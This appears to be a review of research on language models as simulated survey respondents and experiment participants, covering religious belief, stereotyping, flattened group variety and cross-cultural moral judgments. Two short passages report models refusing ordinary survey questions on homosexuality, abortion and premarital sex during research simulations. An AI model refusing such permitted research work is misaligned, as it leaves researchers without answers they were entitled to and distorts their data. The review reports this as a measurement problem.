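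Stating a person's religion may not do much to help a model predict their answers, at least with small models. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B to answer 31 WVS questions as each of about 2,300 Americans, using a profile of up to eight facts, including religion and ethnicity. They also asked the questions without a profile. Adding the profile lowered Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% and raised Qwen's from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would score 27.3%.

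The profile made just as little difference for individual religions. For Protestants, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.4 points and raised Qwen's by 0.2. The largest changes came in very small groups. Qwen's accuracy rose by 4.3 points for 15 Orthodox Christians and fell by 2.6 points for 27 Buddhists, but these groups are too small for either result to mean much.

The study also lists 1,072 of Qwen's 2,359 usable respondents as atheists, which is not credible in a country where the great majority of adults believe in God. These respondents almost certainly told the WVS only that they belonged to no denomination. If the persona prompts used the same label, the models answered as atheists when simulating hundreds of believers.

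### Which religious groups models know best

Predicting a group's most common answer is easier than predicting an individual's answer. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested models on the group task in Singapore, which has large Buddhist, Christian, Muslim and Hindu populations. They took 214 questions from the WVS and divided its 2,012 Singaporean respondents by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by two of these at once. Every group had at least 30 members. They prompted models to respond as "a typical Singaporean" with certain characteristics, such as "Chinese, Buddhist", and counted an answer as correct if it matched the group's most common one.

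GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time on 48 groups defined by two characteristics, and GPT-4o 56.5%. Seven open models with no more than about 8 billion parameters averaged 45.0%. The best of these, at 53.0%, was SEA-LION v3, which its developers had trained for Southeast Asia. For groups defined by religion alone, the seven open models had these average scores:

| Religion | People surveyed | Correct answers |
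|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 346 | 50.7% |
| Roman Catholic | 126 | 47.4% |
| None | 471 | 46.9% |
| Hindu | 111 | 45.9% |
| Muslim | 275 | 45.1% |
| Buddhist | 525 | 43.4% |
| Other | 154 | 42.7% |

The models did worse on Buddhists than on any other named religious group, even though Buddhists are the largest religious group in the sample. A group's size in Singapore therefore cannot explain the ranking. The training text is a likelier cause, since English-language writing contains far more by and about Protestants than Singaporean Buddhists. Protestants' answers may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to how well the training text covers them.

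Tan and colleagues conclude that models better simulate people who are young, male, Chinese or Christian. Their results support this more clearly for Christians than for Chinese people. When the prompt gave only ethnicity, the open models scored 44.6% for South Asians, 44.1% for Chinese and 41.1% for Malays. Among Chinese Singaporeans, they scored 49.4% for Protestants, 44.4% for Buddhists and 43.3% for followers of other religions, many of whom are probably Taoists. The largest gap between these religious groups was wider than any gap between the three ethnic groups.

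Scores also varied with age. The models scored 50.9% for Protestants aged 16 to 24 but only 41.3% for Muslims aged 35 to 44. These groups had 33 and 49 members, and in groups that small, a few different responses can easily change the most common answer on a ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues found that the leading answer's margin was no narrower in smaller groups. But the same margin is much less reliable among 33 people than among 500, so the scores for the smallest groups remain uncertain.

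The overall accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on religious questions. On 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could get them right without any information about religion or ethnicity. The groups differed most on the 12 questions about religious values, none of which had the same most common answer in every group.

Some models declined to answer moral questions. Llama 3.2 3B declined the questions on how justifiable homosexuality and wife-beating are for all 98 groups. It also declined the question on abortion for 95 groups and the one on sex before marriage for 88. A researcher who dropped the missing answers would lose some of the questions on which religious groups are most likely to differ.

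### Too much difference between groups

Models also tend to exaggerate how much a person's group affects their answers. Chen and colleagues measured this with the stereotyping index, which is above zero when a model exaggerates the effect. In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but in the simulations they explained 60% to 69%.

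On the WVS, with single answers, the median index was 0.030 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.087 for Haiku, 0.107 for Sonnet and 0.136 for Llama 3.3-70B. In both families, the larger model stereotyped more. The index was significantly above zero for 31 of 32 combinations of question and group for both Sonnet and the larger Llama, 30 for Haiku and 22 for the smaller Llama. The paper describes these as combinations of a question with country, but there were only 16 questions, so half the combinations must involve another characteristic, probably education. Even so, country must have explained too much of the variation on at least 15 of the 16 questions for both Sonnet and the larger Llama.

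Part of this exaggeration comes from asking the model for a single answer. If it always gives each group's likelier answer, the groups look more opposed than they are. But Sonnet's index hardly fell when the researchers asked for probabilities instead, so its stereotyping must have another cause.

The number of people per country is a more serious concern. The models answered each WVS question for only about 91 people. If they were spread over all 63 countries, most countries had one or two respondents, and country would seem to explain much of the variation even if the answers were random. The real figures do not have this problem because they come from more than 90,000 people, and the paper describes no correction for the difference. The American result is less affected by this problem because about 99 people per question fell into only seven political categories.

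Chen and colleagues did not group people by religion in either survey, so they did not test whether models exaggerate religious differences as well. It seems likely that models do, because religion is as familiar a basis for stereotypes as politics. Their results do show that exaggerated differences between groups could lead to wrong decisions about whom to target.

### Too little variety within them

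Another criticism is that simulated members of a group are too much alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) reported that language models flatten identity groups in this way and also misportray them, giving answers that resemble outsiders' ideas of a group more than its members' own accounts. The study also found that making GPT-4's choice of words more random, an obvious remedy for flattening, did not make its written answers as varied as those of human participants, as Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) note in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*.

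Outsiders are likely to picture a religion by its most visible features, such as the Arabic greetings that small Llama models added when they answered as Indian Muslims.

Flattening and stereotyping often occur together, because a model can understate the differences within groups while exaggerating the differences between them. Suppose half of a country's people are Catholic and half have no religion. Half of the Catholics are devout and rate the importance of God in their lives at 9 out of 10, while the other half are lapsed and rate it at 3. Among people with no religion, half answer 5 and half answer 1. A model that has learned only that Catholics are religious and other people are not might produce the simulated answers below.

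| | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Devout Catholic | 9 | 8 |
| Lapsed Catholic | 3 | 8 |
| Average Catholic | 6 | 8 |
| Average person with no religion | 3 | 2 |
| Variation explained by religion | 26% | 100% |

The simulation doubles the gap between the groups, from three points to six, and removes all the variety within them. A researcher could therefore report either flattening or caricature, depending on whether they looked only at the Catholics or compared the two groups. The error is small for the devout Catholic but large for the lapsed one, whose real answers are like those of an average person with no religion.

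Describing the second person as lapsed might help, but that label has its own stereotype, which is that lapsed believers are sceptics. Many Taiwanese people who have left Buddhism still go to temples, for example, so a model that treated all of them as sceptics would still be wrong about many of them.

### Combinations of beliefs

A simulated sample may have the right shares of believers, weekly churchgoers and supporters of legal abortion but the wrong overlap between these groups. For example, it might contain no churchgoers who support legal abortion. Comparing the sample with a survey one question at a time would not reveal this error.

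Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compared whole questionnaires. They chose 100 questions from the American part of the WVS and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They defined groups by up to eight characteristics, which could include religion, and kept the groups with at least 100 real members. Six models each simulated 100 respondents for every selected group, answering one question at a time with up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3-70B.

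The distance between two questionnaires is the average difference between their answers, adjusted for the length of each scale. For every real person, Kumagae and Kaneko found the most similar simulated respondent and the most similar other real person, then calculated:

Respondent coverage gap = distance to nearest simulated respondent / distance to nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so the ratio depends mainly on the people the sample represents worst. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second sample of real people would.

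| Source of the sample | WVS | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with links between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

The crude method in the third row draws each answer independently at random from the real distribution for that question, so it can easily produce an atheist who believes in hell. Yet it came closer to real people than any of the six language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since both statistical methods used the real answers of the group they were imitating. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers to match the real distribution on every question, the gap on the WVS fell to between 1.13 and 1.15. This was slightly better than independent draws but worse than the statistical model that included links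 between beliefs, which suggests that the language models capture some of those links.

The models failed in two ways. Some produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person, especially on the election survey. Others produced only respondents who resembled typical members of the population, so less typical people had no close match. A second ratio, which measures how far simulated respondents are from the nearest real person, distinguishes these failures. A value above 1 indicates unrealistic combinations, while a value below 1 with a coverage gap above 1 indicates clustering around typical people. On the WVS, Llama 3.3-70B had the lowest value of the six models, at 0.72.

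Respondents simulated by stronger models crowded together at least as much. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a value of 0.69 on the WVS, with coverage gaps of 1.20 and 1.24. On the election survey, both models covered the population about as well as independent draws. Simulating more respondents improved coverage only slowly, and three open models still had gaps above 1 on the WVS with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones.

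These samples miss people with unusual combinations of answers. This group may well include many lapsed or unorthodox believers, but the study does not report results by religion and covers only the United States.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found that simulated beliefs are too closely linked to one another. They compared 28 models' answers to 52 attitude questions with people's answers in the 2024 General Social Survey. One measure was the share of all variation in the answers that a single underlying dimension explains. When this share is high, someone's answers to a few questions are enough to predict most of their other answers. The share was substantially higher for the simulated respondents than for real Americans.

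When the researchers controlled for demographic traits, the links between beliefs also weakened far more in the simulated data than in the human data. The models seem to infer a whole set of opinions from a person's background. They also overemphasised the main dimension and missed weaker patterns that cut across it. In the United States, for example, many Black Protestants combine traditional religious beliefs with support for the Democratic Party. A simulation that placed everyone on a single line from religious conservatives to secular liberals would include few such people.

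A sample of very consistent respondents contains few people with mixed views, so real people with mixed views have no close match in it. This would explain why drawing every answer independently represents people better than simulated beliefs that are too closely linked, even though it removes the links entirely. The two studies also prompted the models differently, and Kumagae and Kaneko's prompts included only a few earlier answers at a time. When the prompts included all of them, coverage improved for every model on both surveys, though it never matched that of the statistical model with links between questions.

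### Other beliefs as a guide

A person's other opinions may be a better guide to their beliefs than demographic facts are. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, tested this with data from Debate.org, a website where people argued and voted on subjects from God to chess. They gave nine open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the older 80% of each user's recorded opinions and had them predict whether the user agreed with the propositions in the remaining 20%. There were 5,775 users and 26,852 opinions to predict.

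The study used macro F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well a model identifies agreement and disagreement. Random guessing scores about 50%.

| Information about the user | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Earlier opinions | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.5% |

On average, earlier opinions were only slightly more useful than demographics, but this varied greatly by subject. Earlier opinions helped predict views on sports and entertainment, while demographics hardly did. For religion, politics and society, demographics greatly improved the predictions and earlier opinions added comparatively little. Of all the categories, the models predicted religious beliefs most accurately. Malone and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that religious and political beliefs depend more on social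 identity than tastes do.

On religion, however, the comparison is partly circular. The "demographics" included the user's own description of their religious and political outlook, as well as facts such as age, income and ethnicity. A model told that a user is an atheist can easily predict the user's response to "There is a god". The result therefore shows that a person's religious label predicts their religious beliefs, but not that a model could infer those beliefs from age or ethnicity, as it would have to with the WVS profiles that Chen and colleagues used.

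Debate.org users also chose which debates to vote on, so they probably held firmer and more consistent views on those subjects than most people do. Predicting what an ordinary churchgoer thinks about hell or karma is likely to be harder, because many people have never had to decide what they believe about such questions.

In one of the paper's examples, a model misread a person even though it had both kinds of information. The profile described a 23-year-old man as agnostic, and he had earlier agreed that people should rely more on logic than on faith. The model referred to his "established atheism" and predicted that he would reject the claim that the universe needs a God to explain it. The prediction is plausible, but the same reasoning could fail on a question that divides agnostics from atheists, such as whether anyone can know that God does not exist.

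## Experiments on belief in unseen things, repeated with simulated participants

A survey records what people believe at one moment. An experiment changes one thing, such as who makes a claim, and measures how people's answers respond. Researchers can run the same experiment on simulated respondents, whom they usually call simulated participants in this setting. The prompt then has three parts, which *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) lists as a description of a person, a stimulus such as a short story, and a questionnaire. The result of interest is a difference:

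Effect = average answer under one condition − average answer under the other

A model that rates every religious claim one point too high makes the same error under both conditions, so the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect can still be right. A model can also match people's initial survey answers and still be wrong about how they would react to new information. For example, two Catholics might give the same survey answer because they are equally sure that God answers prayer, one because of her own experience and the other because she trusts her priest. A scandal involving the priest would probably shake only the second woman's belief.

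*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) is the most direct test of this kind on religious belief. It repeated two published experiments, giving language models the profiles of the original participants. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3-70B, none of which was among the strongest models of December 2026. In these two experiments, the models gave ratings with little or no written reasoning, which may also have limited their performance.

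### A scientist and a spiritual guru

The first experiment measured how much a speaker's identity affects belief in a statement that nobody can check. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two passages of profound-sounding nonsense, generated by a program that strings New Age phrases together. One ends, "It is in refining that we are guided." Each person read one passage attributed to an authority on particle physics and one attributed to a spiritual authority on world religions, then rated each passage's credibility from 1 to 7.

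People in all 24 countries gave the scientist more credit than the guru, by an average of 0.70 points. Religious people gave the guru more credit than others did, which narrowed the gap, but even highly religious people did not favour him overall, contrary to what Hoogeveen and colleagues had expected. The gap was smallest in Japan, China and India, perhaps because a guru fits Eastern traditions better, though the researchers call this speculative. The countries also included Morocco, Turkey, Singapore, Brazil and Chile, an unusually wide range for a psychology experiment. However, the samples did not represent national populations. Singapore's consisted of students, and only 16% of Morocco's participants were women.

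Guan selected 301 of these people, balanced by country and religiosity. Each persona prompt gave the person's country and their answers on religion, including denomination, prayer, and belief in God and an afterlife. The model then rated the same two passages the person had seen, attributed to the same speakers. Guan also collected default answers and wrote two more nonsense passages with the same sentence structure but physics vocabulary. The table shows the scientist's average rating minus the guru's, so a positive number means the scientist was rated higher.

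| | New Age passages, with persona | New Age passages, default | Physics passages, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.64 | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 | +1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 | +0.64 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 | +0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 | +1.30 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | −0.42 | −3.92 | +1.61 |

Four of the six models favoured the guru when simulating people who, on average, favoured the scientist. The other two showed no real preference. The persona prompts moved every model's answers towards the human result, but not far enough for any model to favour the scientist even slightly.

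The ratings of the physics passages suggest why. On these, all six models favoured the scientist, mainly because they rated the guru lower. The models seem to judge a speaker's credibility by subject, so they rate a guru as credible on faith and empathy but not on entropy. This is arguably sensible, since a particle physicist has no special knowledge of empathy. But the people in the experiment did not judge the speakers this way, so a researcher who had used only simulated participants would have reported the opposite effect. No people rated the physics passages, so it is unknown whether they would also rate the guru lower on physics.

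The two versions of the experiment also differed in other ways. People read the passages in their own languages, beside a photograph of a man in robes against a purple galaxy or a man in a suit in front of a blackboard of equations, while the models received only English text. The pictures may explain some of the human preference for the scientist, but they would have to explain all of it for people to match even the two neutral models. The models also rated each passage separately, while people saw both in sequence. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because the human preference for the scientist was slightly larger (0.83) when Hoogeveen and colleagues counted only each person's first rating.

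A more serious weakness is that there were only two passages of each kind, so the reversal could depend on particular phrases. Guan's margins of error do not cover that possibility. The 301 profiles also average about a dozen per country, too few to show whether the models simulated Indians better or worse than Germans.

### When an expert calls it a mystery

The second experiment comes closer to measuring a change of belief, but all its participants lived in the United States. Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), in *Varieties of Ignorance*, recruited 1,004 adults online, of whom 42% were Christian and 25% atheist. They asked each person to name a scientific belief and a religious or spiritual belief that they held without knowing how or why it was true. Answers included "exercise keeps you healthy" and "Christ will return to earth in the future". People who could think of only one kind answered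 only about that kind.

Participants first rated their confidence in the belief from 1 to 7. They then imagined that a trusted expert shared the belief but, when asked how and why the phenomenon happens, replied either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery". Finally, they rated how confident they would be after hearing this. Davoodi and Lombrozo expected such an answer to lower confidence in scientific beliefs more than in religious ones, because several Christian traditions treat mystery as something to accept and even value. They also expected "mystery" to lower confidence in scientific beliefs more than "unknown" would.

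As predicted, confidence fell further for scientific beliefs, but the expert's choice of words made no reliable difference, contrary to the second prediction. Guan gave the models each person's typed beliefs, age, gender, education, religious affiliation and level of religiosity. The models' figures below are the lowest and highest averages among the six.

| | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
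| Starting confidence, religious belief | 5.39 | 5.08 to 5.49 |
| Starting confidence, scientific belief | 5.93 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Change in religious confidence after "unknown" | −0.61 | −0.63 to −0.12 |
| Change in religious confidence after "mystery" | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Change in scientific confidence after "unknown" | −1.00 | −1.24 to −0.61 |
| Change in scientific confidence after "mystery" | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

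The simulated believers' initial confidence was within about a third of a point of the real believers', but the two groups diverged when the expert spoke. If confidence had been measured only once, before the expert spoke, the simulation would have seemed fairly accurate. The close initial match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the prompt told the model that this was a belief "that you hold", and a model needs little knowledge of American Christians to answer such a question with a 5 or a 6.

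Without a persona, the models gave very different answers, rating their confidence in the same kinds of religious belief between 2.10 and 3.38 and in scientific beliefs between 5.48 and 6.07. The persona prompts therefore overrode the models' scepticism about religion in their confidence ratings, but did not make the models respond to the expert as people did.

The simulations were most clearly wrong about the effect of wording. Compared with "unknown", "mystery" lowered scores for people's scientific beliefs by 0.10 points more than for their religious ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In the simulations, the difference was between 0.40 and 0.94 points. The models thus behaved much as Davoodi and Lombrozo had predicted people would. Both the prediction and the models' answers may come from the same familiar idea that mystery belongs in religion but is embarrassing in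 science. If so, a simulated experiment is a poor test of a plausible hypothesis, because the model may have learned the hypothesis from the same culture as the researcher.

In an earlier experiment, Davoodi and Lombrozo asked people how threatening the expert's answer was to science or religion in general. The wording did matter slightly there, and "mystery" added 0.30 points more threat to science than to religion on a seven-point scale. When Guan repeated this part with Haiku and GPT-5, the same difference was between 1.17 and 3.17 points. So when people do make the distinction, these models exaggerate it by a factor of roughly 4 to 11.

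Part of the gap in religious confidence may arise because people give a lower number the second time they are asked, for reasons unrelated to the expert. Guan found that asking twice without an expert hardly changed the ratings of the three models tested, but Davoodi and Lombrozo ran no such check on people. If people's ratings do fall on their own, the models' error on religious confidence is smaller than it appears. This would not explain the error on wording, because people in both wording groups answered twice. The order of questions also affected some models. Haiku's scientific confidence fell by 0.83 points when the scientific belief came first and by 1.95 when it followed the religious one.

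Guan suggests two possible causes. Models may have picked up the contrast in pretraining, because writing about religion often treats mystery as an acceptable answer and writing about science rarely does. Post-training may also have taught them not to challenge religious beliefs. Guan did not compare models before and after post-training, so the experiments cannot separate the two causes. All this evidence comes from one paper, and its only test of religious confidence used a largely Christian American sample. A Thai Buddhist or a Nigerian Muslim may react differently to an expert's ignorance.

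### Starting from a real belief

A study of secular opinions helps show what a simulation of belief change needs. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each subject. Six models then simulated each participant: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B.

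When the prompt included a person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no consistent bias. Their predictions of the final view still missed by an average of 0.64 points (Gemini) to 0.90 points (Llama) on a five-point scale. Even this accuracy came partly from having the starting view in the prompt, because people often kept the view they started with. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

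All six models failed when they had to work out a person's starting view from demographics, personality and familiarity with the subject. They produced too few strong starting views, and their final views were then wrong too. When Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic and personality details from the prompts for three models but kept the real starting view, it made no consistent difference.

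The models also failed to identify what had persuaded people. Participants ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models ranked them in each participant's place. The average correlation between the two rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random ranking would produce. Participants often disagreed with each other about the comments, which makes their rankings hard to predict. Still, researchers are unlikely to learn which argument would work from a model that gets people's final views roughly right but doesn't predict which arguments they find convincing.

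Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up in simulations where participants exchange messages over many rounds. Each round starts with the views from the previous one, so even a simulation that begins with real opinions may drift away from them. Guan's result shows that, for religion, starting with a real belief is not enough to make the responses accurate. The simulated participants in the mystery experiment were each given a real person's belief in that person's own words, and still responded differently from the real participants.

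### A village with spirits

Guan's third experiment has no human version, so it cannot show whether people would treat religious testimony differently from the models. In an invented village, two men forecast the level of the river every week for 20 weeks. One is right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each then explains events in the village, sometimes by a natural cause and sometimes by a spirit. For instance, they attribute a summer fever either to the goat pens or to the spirits of the burial ground. The models rated the probability of each explanation from 0 to 100.

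In five of the six models, simulated participants rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster, but spiritual explanations less than 6 points higher. In Llama 3.3-70B, the forecaster's record made little difference to either rating. In all six models, participants trusted the better forecaster less about natural causes when he said that a river spirit guided him than when he said that he read a marked post in the water.

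The models initially rated the spiritual explanations at 7 out of 100 or lower, perhaps too low for anyone's testimony to make a difference. Guan therefore told the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone knows that spirits exist. This raised those initial ratings to between 26 and 63. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the forecaster's record still added about 25 points to natural explanations and only 5 to 9 to spiritual ones. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek and disappeared for Qwen.

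This second version resembles a persona prompt for someone who takes spirits for granted, as many people in the world do. Running the experiment in a real community would show whether such a person would treat a good forecaster as an authority on spirits. Until then, the reluctance of the participants simulated by Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 could be accurate or another case of keeping religion too separate from everything else.

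### Afterlife, ghosts and punishment

Few other experiments on religious cognition have simulated counterparts. The oldest concerns the afterlife. Psychologists have found that people tend to regard thoughts as less bound to the body than emotions or actions. Asked about a man called John, people say his thoughts are less likely than his emotions or actions to show up in a brain scan, but more likely to continue after his death. In *Davinci the Dualist*, Berent and Sansiveri (2024) asked two now-obsolete OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the post-trained text-davinci-003, about 80 such traits.

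GPT-3 showed the brain-scan effect only weakly. When the model and people were given the same wording, the gap between thoughts and other traits was 4 percentage points for the model and 25 for people. The results for text-davinci-003 depended heavily on wording. Its gap was 82 points when the question used labels such as "thought" and "emotion", but zero when it used only "this". In the afterlife experiment, text-davinci-003 answered "no" for every trait in every version, even when it was told to assume that an afterlife exists. People given that instruction said that thoughts were more likely to survive than other traits.

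The prompts described no participant, so these were the model's default answers, and each new human sample had only 20 people. The failure is still informative, because the model did not accept a premise that the human participants accepted easily. Current models may well do better. Guan's simulated residents, at least, rated spiritual explanations much higher once the prompt said that spirits were real.

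In *If a Medium Can Speak to Ghosts*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Heemskerk (2025) tried to change simulated beliefs with stories. One language model answered as 108 personas that varied in age, gender, religiosity and how often they watched or read about the paranormal. Each persona rated its belief in ghosts, and some rated it again after reading a ghost story told as another person's experience. Religiosity and an interest in the paranormal strongly affected the first rating. The stories slightly lowered belief, which surprised Heemskerk. The model also tended to fall back on scientific arguments, even when they did not suit the persona. An unconvincing story can make real readers more sceptical too, so the drop is hard to interpret without comparing it with the responses of people who read the same stories.

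Nobody seems to have used simulated participants to repeat experiments on karma or supernatural punishment, which test whether people behave better when they expect a god or the cosmos to reward or punish them. A secular experiment gives some reason to doubt that current methods would work. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), simulated players decided how much to contribute to a common fund, with or without the power to punish each other. In the original human experiment, the possibility of punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the simulated players, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. If simulated participants do not respond to punishment by other players as people do, they are unlikely to show how believers respond to the prospect of punishment from God.

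## Moral judgments simulated across cultures

Some of the best results for simulated opinion concern moral judgments. A model can correctly predict a society's average judgment of an act, how much its members disagree, or the reasons for their judgments, but getting one right does not guarantee getting the others right. Models come close to average American judgments, but they understate disagreement unless the prompt asks about it directly. The studies with the best results do not test religious reasons.

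### Average verdicts

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for the models. In the study, 727 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, rated 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from earlier research, so human ratings of them may have been in the models' training data. For the other half, the researchers changed morally important details, such as how much harm an act caused or whether the person intended it. GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-32B then rated the same scenarios.

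The models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 or 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones. A model can reach a fairly high correlation just by telling the helpful acts in the set from the harmful ones, so the size of the errors is more informative. GPT-5 was typically off by about one point and Qwen by about three-quarters of a point, while the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by about a quarter of a point.

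The prompt asked how ethical each act was without naming a country or persona, so these were default answers. They resembled Americans' answers.

Dillion and colleagues also answer an earlier criticism. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* had reported that models often missed it when a rewording changed a scenario's meaning. But some of its reworded scenarios made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found them confusing and disagreed more about them. The models' errors were about one point larger on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. After Dillion and colleagues accounted for confusion and disagreement, the gap was 0.44 points and no longer statistically significant. This suggests that badly written scenarios caused much of the gap, but 30 pairs of scenarios are too few to show that it had disappeared.

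### Asking for the whole distribution

To test disagreement in other countries, Dillion and colleagues used 38 moral beliefs about family life and gender roles from the 2022 ISSP survey, which covered 32 countries. The main results concern the 36 questions with fixed answer options. The models were GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3-70B.

Each prompt gave the question, the country, the number of people who had answered and the answer scale, with every option labelled in words. These labels help prevent the kind of error that made Wang's models rank European countries backwards on same-sex rights. The researchers then obtained a distribution of answers in several ways. The usual method is to have the model answer as one randomly chosen participant and repeat this 500 times. They also had the model state the percentage of people who would choose each option. In another version, the model estimated the average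 and standard deviation, which the researchers turned into a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. Finally, they averaged the stated percentages with the bell curve.

One of their measures is the total variation distance:

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |P − Q|

P is the real share of people who choose an option, and Q is the simulated share. The result is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the survey. The table gives this share for all 32 countries combined.

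| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as a random participant, 500 times | 52% | 55% |
| Answering as 500 real people from each country | not tested | 37% |
| Bell curve from average and standard deviation | 27% | 30% |
| Blend of bell curve and stated percentages | 17% | 25% |
| Stated percentages | 13% | 24% |

GPT-4.1's error fell by three-quarters when it stated percentages. Repeated answers do badly because a model tends to give much the same reply each time. Llama's personas, which included religious affiliation, did better than repeated answers but worse than every method in the table that asked about the population directly.

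The blend was slightly better than stated percentages alone for both models on a measure that also counts how far answers must move along the scale. The blend averages two estimates of the same distribution, so some of their errors cancel out. The researchers did not average over different wordings of a question, and their results do not show how much rewording would change the percentages.

The bell curve is particularly weak on religiously divisive questions. If half of a country rates abortion at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 10, the average is 5.5, and the curve spreads people across the whole scale instead of showing two camps. Stated percentages can preserve the camps, but in the American test, Qwen gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and its bell curves were more accurate.

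The models could also partly predict when people would disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation for each American scenario had a correlation of 0.53 with the real figures. However, its stated confidence in its moral ratings was unrelated to the size of its errors, so a researcher could not use that confidence to decide which ratings to trust.

The ISSP data came out after both models' training ended, which rules out simple recall of the 2022 results. But this was the survey's fifth round on family and gender roles, and the models may have learned from reports on the earlier ones.

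### Countries that models match poorly

The models were not consistently more accurate for Western countries than for non-Western ones. The table lists the five countries whose average answers each model estimated most accurately and the five it estimated least accurately.

| Model | Most accurate | Least accurate (worst first) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden, Germany | Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan, Denmark |
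| Llama 3.3-70B | India, South Africa, United States, Switzerland, Italy | Japan, Slovenia, Finland, France, Philippines |

Japan was the hardest country for both models, and France was also among the worst five for both. Even with the best method for each country, GPT-4.1 put from 15% (India) to 32% (Taiwan) of answers on the wrong option. Dillion and colleagues do not report results for each belief, so their study cannot show whether models do worse on, say, divorce than on working mothers.

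It is also unclear how much information the models had about individual countries. GPT-4.1's estimates had a correlation of 0.60 with real averages, but this figure pools 36 questions, which can inflate a correlation. The paper does not compare the models with a baseline that gives every country the international average, or test whether they ranked countries correctly on any single question.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested more directly whether models reflect differences between two countries. They asked ten American and ten Chinese models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the 19 WVS questions on whether acts are justifiable, and compared the ratings with those of 2,808 people in China and 2,357 in the United States. The similarity score depends on which acts someone finds more or less justifiable than others,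 so a general tendency to give high ratings does not affect it. A score of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means no relationship.

Every model with usable answers was closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On average, similarity to the Americans was about 0.3 higher, while matching the persona or the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only about 0.04 each. Chinese models leaned very slightly less towards American views. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of parents beating children and of people claiming benefits they are not entitled to. Without a persona, five models refused at least one question every time, such as the one on abortion, and the researchers left them out of the comparison without personas.

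This result need not contradict the more favourable one, because Haslett and colleagues collected single ratings rather than stated percentages. Neither study tested both methods on the same Chinese data.

Earlier researchers hoped to find cultural differences by translating moral dilemmas. Many used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, adapted the problem to self-driving cars and collected answers from around the world about whom a car should spare. According to Dillion and colleagues, Ahmad and Takemoto found in 2025 that models often came close to the combined preferences of people worldwide. But a worldwide average may not describe any particular society.

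Haslett and colleagues review work from 2024 which found that larger and newer models answer dilemmas more consistently across languages. Greater consistency is an improvement if the earlier differences came from poor understanding of some languages, but not if speakers of different languages really disagree. The small effect of Chinese prompts in 2025 suggests that translating prompts does little by itself to bring out local moral views.

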